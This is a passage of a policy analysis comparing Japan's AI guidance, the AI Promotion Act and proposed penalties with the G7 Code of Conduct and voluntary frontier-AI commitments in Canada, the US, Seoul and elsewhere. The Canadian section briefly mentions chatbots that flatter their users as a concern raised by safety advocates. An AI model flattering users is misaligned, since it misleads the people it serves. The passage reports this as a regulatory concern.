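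The ministries weakened the verb, but they also made the Code easier to find. In version 1.1, they listed only the points on which the Code went beyond the Guiding Principles, often in one or two sentences per action, and referred readers to the appendix for the rest. The main text therefore omitted the seven groups of risk in action 1, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the list of what a transparency report should contain. The main text of version 1.2 includes both in full.

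The reprint removed the ministries' own explanations, at least one of which went further than the Code. Under the third principle, version 1.1 asked companies to explain their decisions, starting with the source of the data, and to document and publish the explanation. The Code's action on transparency reports does not ask developers to publish where their data came from. Item D-6) ii, which applies to all developers, still covers how they collect training data, but they can give that information to their customers without publishing it.

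The Japanese guidelines reprint the Code as it stood in October 2023, and that copy will stay the same until the ministries replace it. The G7 calls the Code a living document and could revise it. If the G7 added a threshold or a deadline, a Japanese developer who relied on the guidelines could be working from an old version. The ministries do note that the Code may change, so a careful reader would know to check for a newer version.

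### A retreat, or a return to voluntary status

The new wording on the Code looks like a retreat from the earlier Japanese versions. For two years the government told developers of the most advanced systems that they should comply with the Code, using the same word it uses for obeying the law. It now only recommends that they read it. Over the same period, the models became more capable and the Code's provisions on dangerous capabilities became more relevant.

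Someone who starts from the G7 texts could instead see the ministries' change as correcting an overstatement, leaving the Code as voluntary as before. "Should comply with" made a voluntary text sound closer to a regulation. It also fit poorly with the Code's many "are encouraged to" passages, since it is hard to say what complying with an encouragement would involve.

Several other edits also suggest a return to the G7's own terms. The ministries replaced their own title for Section D, "Common Guiding Principles for AI Business actors involved in advanced AI systems", with the title of the G7 document. They removed their explanations of the principles and replaced their summary of the Code with the original text. They also renamed the part of the appendix that contains the full Code. Its title in version 1.1 described the contents as matters to be observed in developing advanced systems,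 and it is now the name of the Code. The new title for Section D already appears in *AI事業者ガイドライン（案）* (2026), a draft that the ministries prepared as a meeting paper, so they had settled on at least some of these changes before the final edit.

However, the new wording on the Code is softer than the G7's. The G7 ministers, with Japan in the chair, used the stronger verb for the Code and the weaker one for the Guiding Principles, and version 1.2 reverses that emphasis. If the ministries had wanted only to restore the Code's original status, they could have repeated the G7's call for developers to commit to it. Overall, the edits look mainly like an attempt to reproduce the G7 texts faithfully, but on the Code the ministries asked for less than the G7 does.

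The practical loss is probably modest, because neither version was binding. But a customer or journalist could previously point out that a developer was departing from what its own government said it should do, and that argument no longer works against a developer that has read the Code and rejected part of it. A customer can still write the Code's requirements into a contract, and the guidelines encourage companies to settle their responsibilities this way.

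### What the change means for reporting

The sentence on the Reporting Framework keeps its earlier verb, so developers of advanced systems that comply with the Code "are expected to participate" by completing the questionnaire. The ministries also list benefits reported by earlier participants, such as better coordination between teams and a way to compare their governance with international standards. By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them Japanese companies.

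The sentence about reporting is the same, but the change elsewhere affects which developers it covers. When every developer of an advanced system was supposed to comply with the Code, all of them were in effect expected to report. Now that complying is a choice, a developer can avoid this expectation by not following the Code. The companies with the weakest practices therefore have the least reason to report.

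In the Japanese version, the ministries also encourage providers to report, noting that they too can answer most of the framework's questions and referring them to the benefits of taking part. The English translation omits the sentence that says this, so a foreign provider relying on the translation could easily conclude that reporting is only for developers.

### A company that trains and sells its own model

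Suppose a Japanese company trains its own large language model and sells it to hospitals as a service that drafts letters to patients. Its personnel department also uses the model to help assess job applicants. The company is a developer, a provider and a business user at once, so all five parts of the guidelines are relevant to it. The ministries note that the three roles can belong to departments of the same business.

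As a developer, the company follows Part 3. If it trains the model on medical records, it must handle them as the law on personal information requires. It should check whether the model writes worse letters for some groups of patients than for others, keep records that would help trace mistakes, and document how it collected and labelled the data. It should also decide what the model can safely be used for. For example, it might approve the model for drafting letters that a doctor will check, but not for recommending treatment.

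As a provider, it follows Part 4 and should keep the service within the limits its own developers set. It should check whether conditions in the hospitals differ from those the developers expected, for example if a hospital uses scanned handwriting and the developers assumed typed notes. It should tell the hospitals that the service uses AI, explain the known risks and inform them when something goes wrong. It also writes the terms of service, publishes a privacy policy and warns the hospitals against entering personal data improperly.

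The personnel department follows Part 5. It should tell applicants that it uses AI to help assess them, have a person make the decision, and explain the decision to applicants who ask. That person should guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

The hospitals are business users and have their own duties under Part 5, such as staying within the intended uses. The guidelines do not apply to the patients, who do not use AI for business, but the company and the hospitals should still protect them from harm. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, it should take the same care over safety as a developer.

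The ministries expect developers and providers to check on each other. The developer explains the model's weaknesses to the provider, and a provider that finds bias asks the developer to reassess the model. A contract can support these exchanges between separate firms, and each firm has a commercial reason to notice the other's mistakes. This safeguard is weaker when one company fills both roles, because the exchanges are then between departments that answer to the same managers.

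The company should act in line with the Guiding Principles whether or not its model is advanced. The passage on the Code and the expectation to report apply only if the company itself decides that the model is advanced. Its model might be the best in Japan and still trail the world's leading models, and the G7's definition does not specify which comparison to use.

If a developer decides that its model is advanced, the ministries encourage it to refer to the Code. A developer that follows all eleven of the Code's actions would publish a transparency report, protect the model's weights and have independent outsiders test the model for dangerous capabilities. The twelve items for developers do not specifically require any of these steps. The ministries would also expect the developer to take part in the Reporting Framework.

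Suppose instead that the company reads the Code and decides against independent testing because it is too expensive. Under version 1.1, this decision would have gone against the government's guidance on the Code. Under version 1.2, the company has done what the passage on the Code recommends, although it should still take "appropriate measures" against risks under the first Guiding Principle. It could argue that its own tests were appropriate, and the guidelines do not appoint anyone to decide whether they were. If it also sells the service abroad, the ministries remind it to obey each country's laws and note that some governments are taking measures on advanced systems, such as safety assessments before release.

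## What gives the Japanese guidance force

A developer that ignores the AI Guidelines for Business faces no fine or loss of licence. Japan's 2025 AI statute carries no penalties either. Pressure on the developer therefore has to come from ministers' requests, customers, or older laws that courts and regulators already enforce.

### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Most of its 28 articles are instructions to the government, such as funding research, sharing computing facilities and training specialists. It also created the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the other ministers. Four articles matter most to a developer, in the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*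 (2025):

- Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI should try to use it actively, and they "must cooperate" with the government's measures.
- Under Article 13, the government has to establish guidelines that follow "the purport of the international norms".
- Under Article 16, the government studies AI trends and analyses cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights. It then gives businesses guidance and advice, or takes "other necessary measures".
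- Under Article 18, the government adopts a Basic Plan for AI.

Under the Act, companies "must cooperate", while universities and research institutes only have to "endeavor to cooperate". But the Act does not define a failure to cooperate, penalize one, or let officials inspect a company or demand its documents. The headquarters "may ask" companies for help when it particularly needs it. Gujima Mitsuhiro of the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) concludes that businesses have only duties of effort and cooperation.

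The Act has no separate category for frontier developers. It covers any technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, so companies training frontier models have the same duties as companies selling simpler AI products, such as spam filters.

### The guideline under Article 13

On 19 December 2025 the ministers adopted the guideline that Article 13 requires, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). It is short and addresses everyone, including ministries, local governments and citizens. It lists ten elements to consider, such as safety, fairness and transparency, and deliberately sets no single standard of what is appropriate. Under the guideline, businesses should pay particular attention to five matters: AI governance, transparency, safety, plans for keeping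 services running in an emergency, and relations with the people whose data they use.

The guideline names the Hiroshima Process in its main text, but the practical references are in footnotes. Under the guideline, businesses "should" use international norms, and a footnote gives the Code of Conduct and the Guiding Principles for All AI Actors as examples. Another footnote recommends the Reporting Framework as one way to manage risks. The G7 texts have a weak statutory basis, because the Act obliges the government to follow international norms and the government counts the Code among them. That obligation applies only to the government, while companies receive a recommendation in a document meant to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts".

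The guideline has no provisions specific to frontier developers. It calls red-teaming and independent testing "desirable" for AI in general, and it does not mention biological weapons or the theft of model weights. Its only passage singling out AI "with significant social impact" concerns sharing the benefits with copyright holders and other owners of data. The guideline is more demanding than the Code on training data. It says a company asked to disclose its training data should respond as far as possible, and should at least discuss the request when the data are a trade secret.

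The AI Guidelines for Business are older, longer and more practical than the Article 13 guideline, but they have no statutory basis. The headquarters treats them as one of several "other domestic guidelines" that businesses should use, and wants ministries to revise all of these to match the Article 13 guideline. In that guideline, the headquarters wrote in December that businesses should "utilize" international norms such as the G7 Code. Three months later, in their own guidelines, the two ministries only encouraged developers of advanced systems to refer to it.

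### The Basic Plan

The Cabinet approved the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026. Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributes the early revision to rapid advances in AI and reports that the government had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when it warned of cyberattacks.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) directs the work of ministries and creates no duties for companies. In it, the government promises to develop and expand the Hiroshima Process. Unlike the Article 13 guideline, the plan deals directly with "highly capable frontier AI". Ministries are to use such models to look for weaknesses in important government systems, and Japan's AI Safety Institute is to evaluate the models for threats to national security. The government also promises to use Article 16 more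 quickly and to keep the AI Promotion Act under review.

### Investigations and public naming

The Cabinet Office carried out its first studies under Article 16 in 2025, before the headquarters existed, and reported the results in *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*. One study was about apps that make sexual deepfakes, and the other was about AI in hiring and staff evaluation. The second found no major problems, although officials suspected that fairness was given too little consideration in some newer interview systems. The Cabinet Office named no company in either study and promised to keep monitoring both subjects.

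In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X Corp, a foreign company, to stop a misuse of Grok, the AI service on Elon Musk's platform X. Users had been making fake sexual images of real people, and the Cabinet Office wanted the problem fixed immediately. According to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026), the company had not replied by 16 January. Onoda Kimi, the minister for AI strategy, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures. The Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that guidance under the AI law might follow if X did not improve. Formal guidance was thus the government's next step after an unanswered request, though X would have been free to ignore the guidance as well.

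Lawyers disagree on whether the government can go further and name an uncooperative company. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide written by practising lawyers, says it can, under Article 16. Gujima writes that policymakers have discussed the idea but that no formal mechanism exists. Article 16 does not mention publishing names, so the government would have to treat publication as one of the article's "other necessary measures". The dispute may matter little in practice, because a minister can name a company at a press conference, as Onoda did. Naming works best on a company that cares about its reputation in Japan.

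### Government purchasing and private contracts

The government can also set conditions when it buys AI. On 27 May 2025 it adopted a guideline for ministries that buy and use generative AI, which covers the risks officials should consider in procurement. The two ministries behind the AI Guidelines for Business say that officials drafted the procurement guideline with those guidelines in mind. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer to oversee how it uses generative AI and manages the risks.

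The Japanese government is a potentially large customer for AI developers. About 180,000 government employees have access to its AI service, Gennai, and the Cabinet Office wants to be able to choose between models without depending too much on one supplier. A developer that wants this business has a reason to answer officials' questions about safety. But the procurement guideline is for officials and has no effect on a company that does not sell to the government.

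Private customers can write parts of the guidance into their contracts. Minoda Yuka, a lawyer at Oh-Ebashi, notes that the appendix to the AI Guidelines for Business includes advice on contract terms. If a developer promises a bank that it will test each new version of a model for bias and then fails to, the bank can claim damages or end the contract.

The deepfake study contains good evidence that contracts can work. The Cabinet Office examined about 50 web apps that could reportedly make sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. Cloud companies had suspended the others or told them to disable the function because they broke the companies' own terms of service. The Cabinet Office did not cite the government's guidance as a reason. Such terms also can't stop a program that someone has already downloaded, and the study found at least 10,000 image and video programs available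 to download, some of which could make such deepfakes.

### Negligence claims and existing law

Under Japan's Civil Code, a person who negligently infringes someone else's rights has to pay damages. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent could use official guidance as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The guidance would help a claimant most where it is specific, for instance on keeping records or checking for bias. The Code of Conduct, which the ministries only recommend as a reference, would help less. A developer could also cite the guidance in its defence.

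This route is still largely theoretical. Digital Agency papers from September 2025 list the first meeting of a study group on civil liability for the use of AI. In the mid-2026 draft of the second Basic Plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the government was still planning to study who should be responsible when AI causes harm. It also planned guidelines on how tort law applies to the unauthorised use of a person's voice.

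Other laws already bind AI companies, whether or not they follow the guidance. Gujima gives three examples:

- *Privacy law.* A company may break the law if it uses personal data in an AI system for a purpose that it has not stated.
- *Copyright law.* An AI output can infringe copyright if it is similar to an existing work and derives from it. Courts may presume the second if the work was in the training data.
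- *Consumer law.* A company may be liable if it publishes misleading AI-generated advertising without checking it.

The draft plan also refers to a privacy bill that would add financial penalties for some violations. The bill would also relax consent rules for personal data used only for certain kinds of AI development.

Industry regulators can also pass on the guidance. On 3 March 2026, the health ministry (厚生労働省) sent the Article 13 guideline to the Japan Hospital Association and asked it to inform its members (*「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針」の周知について（依頼）*, 2026). A hospital may take such a notice more seriously because it comes from its own regulator, but the ministry did not order hospitals to do anything.

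These laws cover many of the guidelines' provisions on data but few of the Code's provisions on dangerous capabilities. None of Gujima's examples would require a developer to test whether its model can help with a cyberattack.

### The AI Safety Institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2024, evaluates AI models and writes guides on what to look for in a safety evaluation and how to carry out red-teaming. The guides are voluntary, but they let customers ask for something more precise than "appropriate" testing, and they make it harder for a developer to argue that nobody knew how to test.

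AISI has had less influence over frontier models before their release. On the day the headquarters adopted the guideline, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for AISI to become a body that developers worldwide would ask to test their frontier models before announcing them. The proposal, 自由民主党's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), used Britain's institute as its benchmark. Under this plan, AISI would still rely on developers to request the tests. The July 2026 Basic Plan promised more technical staff and a way to use AISI's results in the government's rules and guidelines.

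### A foreign developer with Japanese users

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model and has no office in Japan. It offers a chatbot to Japanese consumers and sells access to the model to Japanese businesses. It has read the Code and decided against independent testing for dangerous capabilities.

The government considers the company covered by the AI Promotion Act because the Article 13 guideline expressly includes overseas businesses. Officials can give the company guidance and ask it to cooperate. If the company does not reply, officials are in the same position as the Cabinet Office was with X.

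If the company refuses to test, it could lose out on government contracts it seeks. A large Japanese bank might insist on independent tests before buying, but a small firm or a consumer will probably have to accept the company's standard terms. Japan's privacy law applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Japan when serving them, even if the servers are in America.

A harmed user could sue for negligence, but would have to show that the missing tests led to the harm and might then have to enforce the judgment in the United States. No one can sue until someone has been harmed, and the main purpose of testing for dangerous capabilities is to act before then. Before any harm occurs, only a customer or a persuasive official could change the company's mind.

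### The arguments for and against guidance

Supporters of the Japanese approach worry, as the ministries do, that detailed rules would lag behind the technology and hold back innovation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* links this view to the government's philosophy of "agile governance". Gujima also considers the combination of guidance and existing law flexible and effective. The business lobby 新経済連盟 (the Japan Association of New Economy) supported the voluntary approach in its December 2025 opinion on the draft guideline.

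The government has worked quickly. It adopted the Article 13 guideline about six months after the Act became law and revised the Basic Plan less than seven months after the first version. But the business lobby complained that it had only about a week to comment on the draft guideline and asked for about a month. The guideline is voluntary and depends on companies' support, so rushing the consultation could weaken it.

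Critics object that a company can ignore official advice without consequences. In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, the technology journalist Faisal (2026) calls Japan the most permissive major economy on AI regulation. In June 2026, seven government advisers on the Cabinet Office's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council argued that modernising regulation should include new or stricter rules where the risks justify them. They also called for stronger enforcement to keep competition fair, since a company that takes costly precautions is at a disadvantage if its rivals can skip them.

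The case for flexibility is strongest for the content of the rules, but it does not justify leaving the government unable to act when a company refuses to talk to it. A law could leave technical details to guidelines that officials update every year and still let them order a company to fix a serious problem.

### The penalties proposed in November 2026

The government is considering a law of this kind. On 11 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Under the draft, companies whose AI performs above a certain level would have to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could make recommendations and then issue orders backed by penalties.

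A week later the group presented a fuller outline. 日本時事新聞 reports that the duties would apply to providers of high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This would give Japanese law its first special category for something close to frontier AI. The duties would also cover foreign companies. Penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, so a company with poor safety measures would first have a chance to improve them.

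By the end of the month the government had settled the main points of the amendment, including a duty to report serious incidents, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Faisal reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. He lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek among the developers the amendment would cover. The fine is small for such companies, so an order to change a service would probably matter more to them.

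The Diet has not passed the amendment, and the government still aims to promote AI. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reports that the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council is discussing how to remove rules that hinder AI use, with recommendations due around May 2027. Enforcement abroad may be the hardest part of the new law. In mid-November IT之家, again relaying Kyodo, reported that the government had yet to work out how to protect Japanese users effectively if the rules covered American model developers. Inspectors cannot simply enter an office in California, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in Japan.

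## Voluntary codes and guidance in other countries

Japan's ministries refer developers to the G7 Code of Conduct, but other governments have mostly asked companies for promises worded separately from the Code. A parallel commitment is a promise a company makes to one government, or at one summit, that overlaps with the G7 Code without adopting it. A company can keep such a promise without consulting the Code, and the promise stays the same if the G7 revises the Code.

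Three commitments parallel to the G7 Code matter most to frontier developers: Canada's code for generative AI, the White House commitments of 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some of the overlap with the G7 Code is deliberate, because the Code builds on policies that G7 members already had, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa. Of the 16 original Seoul signatories, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* counted nine that had also signed the White House commitments and two, Cohere and IBM, that had signed Canada's code. The paper found none that had explicitly endorsed the G7 Code, although Anthropic had said that the Code would inform its practices.

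### Canada's code for developers and managers

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, launched the country's voluntary code on 27 September 2023. It took effect immediately, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023). The industry department had consulted the public for about six weeks and heard from 92 respondents.

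Canada's voluntary code covers generative systems that people can adapt to many purposes. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples and excludes tools for narrow, low-risk jobs such as correcting grammar. The code has no numerical threshold, but the examples make its scope easier to apply than the G7's criterion of "most advanced" systems. Its scope is also wider, because it covers a general-purpose chatbot even if better ones exist.

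Signatories commit to working towards six outcomes:

- *Accountability.* Organisations understand their role, manage risks and share information with other firms.
- *Safety.* They assess risks and put safeguards in place before deployment.
- *Fairness and equity.* They assess the effects on fairness during development and deployment.
- *Transparency.* They publish enough for consumers to make informed choices and for experts to judge whether the firm has dealt with the risks.
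- *Human oversight and monitoring.* They watch how people use the system and update it when problems appear.
- *Validity and robustness.* The system works as intended, resists cyberattacks and behaves in ways its makers understand.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) lists 18 measures under these outcomes and divides them between developers and managers. Developers choose the methods, collect the data, and build and test the model. Managers put the system into operation, control its settings and who can use it, and monitor it. The number of measures that apply also depends on whether the system is available for public use.

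| | Any advanced generative system | A system available for public use |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12 measures | 16 measures |
| Managers | 5 measures | 6 measures |

For every advanced system, a developer should assess and reduce the risks, check the training data for bias, test the model in several ways, including red-teaming, and keep a database of reported incidents. If the system is available to the public, the developer should also have a third party audit it before release, publish information on its capabilities and limits, provide a free way to detect its output, and describe the types of training data used. A manager's main tasks are to monitor for harm and to make sure that nobody mistakes the system for a human.

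The department illustrates these roles with a system that gives inaccurate health advice. The manager should notice the problem and may be able to fix it by changing its own safeguards. If only the developer can fix it, the manager reports the incident, and the developer records it and updates the system. This is more specific than the G7 Code, which addresses developers and largely leaves open how they divide the work with other firms. A company that both builds and runs a system takes on both sets of measures.

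Canada's code is also stricter than the G7's in places. The G7 code only encourages developers to keep incident records, and its list of contents for a transparency report does not include training data. But the Canadian code covers dangerous capabilities in much less detail. It has a general measure on malicious use but no list of risks such as biological weapons or self-replication, and its cybersecurity measure does not mention model weights. Its third-party audit measure applies only to systems for public use, so it does not cover a powerful model that a developer keeps in-house.

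### Who signed it

The code had 14 signatories in early November 2023 and 46 by June 2026. They include IBM, Mastercard, the bank CIBC, a charity for blind people, Quebec's regulator of real-estate brokers and Cohere, which is Canada's main developer of large language models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Midjourney have not signed. These firms include the makers of all four systems that the department gives as examples of what the code should cover.

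Shopify, Canada's largest technology company, also did not join the code. The Logic reported that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, dismissed it as a product of exaggerated fears about AI and wrote, "I won't support it."

The mix of signatories partly reflects the code's design, since a bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model can sign as a manager and has only five or six measures to carry out. In March 2025 the government published a guide for managers and announced six more signatories, according to the National Law Review. The guide refers readers to international standards and to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to an OECD analyst's summary, *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026). The growth in signatories is therefore better evidence about Canadian businesses that use AI than about frontier developers.

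### After the planned statute lapsed

The government intended the code to be temporary. According to openparliament.ca, a Canadian official told members of Parliament that it was "a bridge between now and when regulation will be in place". The official added that the code's headings matched those of the government's paper on the planned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, so companies that signed early would be well prepared for the law. Canada would work on the G7 texts separately.

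Canada's government introduced the law in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which passed its second reading in April 2023. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended ahead of the 2025 election, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains, and a new Parliament would have to introduce a new one.

The code survived, but its wording changed. In its *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023), Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada told firms to apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation" under the planned Act. By June 2026 the department had removed that reference to future regulation, although its FAQ page still describes the Act as being before Parliament.

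Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI task force is split*, reported that industry groups among the Canadian government's advisers favoured light regulation, while academics wanted legislation immediately. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, the government promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a certification programme for trustworthy products, and work with frontier companies on cyber and national security threats. The law firm Miller Thomson concludes that the government is not considering a comprehensive AI law for now.

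The government is also legislating, but more narrowly, on AI chatbots. Bill C-34, which it introduced on 10 June 2026, would give the companies behind them a duty to act responsibly. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, quotes two advocates who welcomed the bill. One warned that its effect would depend on the details, and the other wanted more action on chatbots that flatter their users. The duty could apply to foreign firms that never signed the code, but it might not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

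On frontier models, Canada has instead worked with other countries. In September the AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a new AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In November Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, according to Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. OpenAI and Anthropic have not signed Canada's own code. The Paris Call's commitments are loose. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk.

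### The White House commitments

Seven companies originally signed the White House commitments, from which the G7 took much of its wording. Eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The promises covered fewer models than their headings suggest. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it would not have covered a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, which made the promises meaningful for smaller developers such as Cohere.

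The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but according to the paper, nobody undid the commitments. They have no expiry date, and the White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

### Seoul and the point at which a risk is intolerable

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories included companies outside the G7, such as Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

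The text, which is reprinted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not mention the Hiroshima Process. It begins with a list of existing good practices that closely follows the White House commitments and therefore overlaps with the G7 Code. Its main addition is a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the framework, a company should:

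1. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it
2. assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is
3. explain how safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold
4. describe what it will do if a model reaches the threshold anyway

The companies' strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The G7 Code has no equivalent, since it has no provision for companies to decide in advance how much risk would be too much.

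Under the G7 Code, the developer whose model can find and exploit unknown software flaws can release it and maintain that its measures were appropriate. A Seoul signatory should already have written down how much help with cyberattacks would be too much. Its threshold might be a model that can break into a well-defended company network without expert help. If tests show that the model can do this and the safeguards keep failing, the developer has promised not to release it. Anyone who sees the test results can compare them with the threshold.

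The company still has a great deal of control. It chooses the threshold, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and can change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. It can also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a disproportionate degree. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, which partly guards against this, but the text gives no one the power to reject a bad threshold.

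Common thresholds would reduce this problem. The companies' promise did not depend on governments completing them, but the day after the companies' announcement, according to the UK government, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop them, including for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons.

### Guidance in the United Kingdom, Singapore, India and Australia

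Governments at the Seoul summit also endorsed the Hiroshima Process more directly than the companies did. The leaders' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supported putting the G7 Code into practice. Ten countries and the EU signed it, including the United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia. Their domestic guidance is less closely related to the Code.

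*The United Kingdom.* The British government published voluntary guidance, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, on 27 October 2023, three days before the G7 finished the Code. The guidance covers many of the same subjects as the Code, including red-teaming, the security of model weights and labels for AI-generated content. It is closer to the Seoul commitments on responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Bommasani and colleagues note that the government also asked companies to share their policies on this. In July 2024 a new government proposed binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

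Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, from May 2024, has nine parts, including incident reporting, testing, security, the origin of content, safety research and AI for the public good. These six all have counterparts in the Code. The framework arranges them in its own way and also discusses how to divide responsibility among the firms involved in a system. It resembles the Code but does not use it as a standard that developers should meet.

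*India.* The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are based on seven broad principles, such as accountability and "innovation over restraint". They favour existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI statute, and propose a national database of AI incidents. India belongs to the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. Its guidelines share general aims with the Code but do not reproduce its eleven actions.

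*Australia.* The October 2025 Guidance for AI Adoption gives organisations six practices, including naming who is accountable, testing and monitoring systems, and keeping humans in control. It covers any business that builds or uses AI, so it has little on the dangerous capabilities in the Code's first action. Australia deals with those mainly through its AI Safety Institute, which by June 2026 was working with Canada on how to evaluate models.

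A frontier developer that already follows the Code would find little new in the Singaporean, Indian or Australian texts. The Code covers more than they do. For example, a company could follow the Australian guidance carefully and never test whether its model helps with biological weapons.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

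The researchers searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every indicator for each company, giving one point if the company had published enough evidence and zero otherwise. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

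The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the commitments already suited the first group's business better.

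| White House commitment | Average score | Closest action in the G7 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 7 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 3 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 8 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 4 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 1 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 9 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 2 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 6 |

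The top result overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and received full credit for marking such content. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best score on any commitment.

Weight security had the lowest average score, whether one uses the paper's figure of 17% or its figure of 23%. The two figures differ because the paper scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. At least ten companies scored zero on weight security. Red-teaming also scored low, although testing is the first promise in both the White House text and the G7 Code. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for all the risks on the White House's list, and only those two had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise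 the models.

### What a public score can miss

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though the company may have done the work privately. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. This caveat matters most for weight security, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But every indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

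The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps without subtracting points for conduct that undermined them. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

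Companies' own claims do not reliably show whether they have kept their commitments. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bounty programme for security flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic set a better example with a web page that lists its promises, including those that overlap with the G7 Code, alongside what it has done on them. The researchers recommend that future commitments require such reports, define what counts as success and fit each company's role, since a firm that builds no models, for instance, has few model weights to protect.

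### Early evidence on the Seoul commitments

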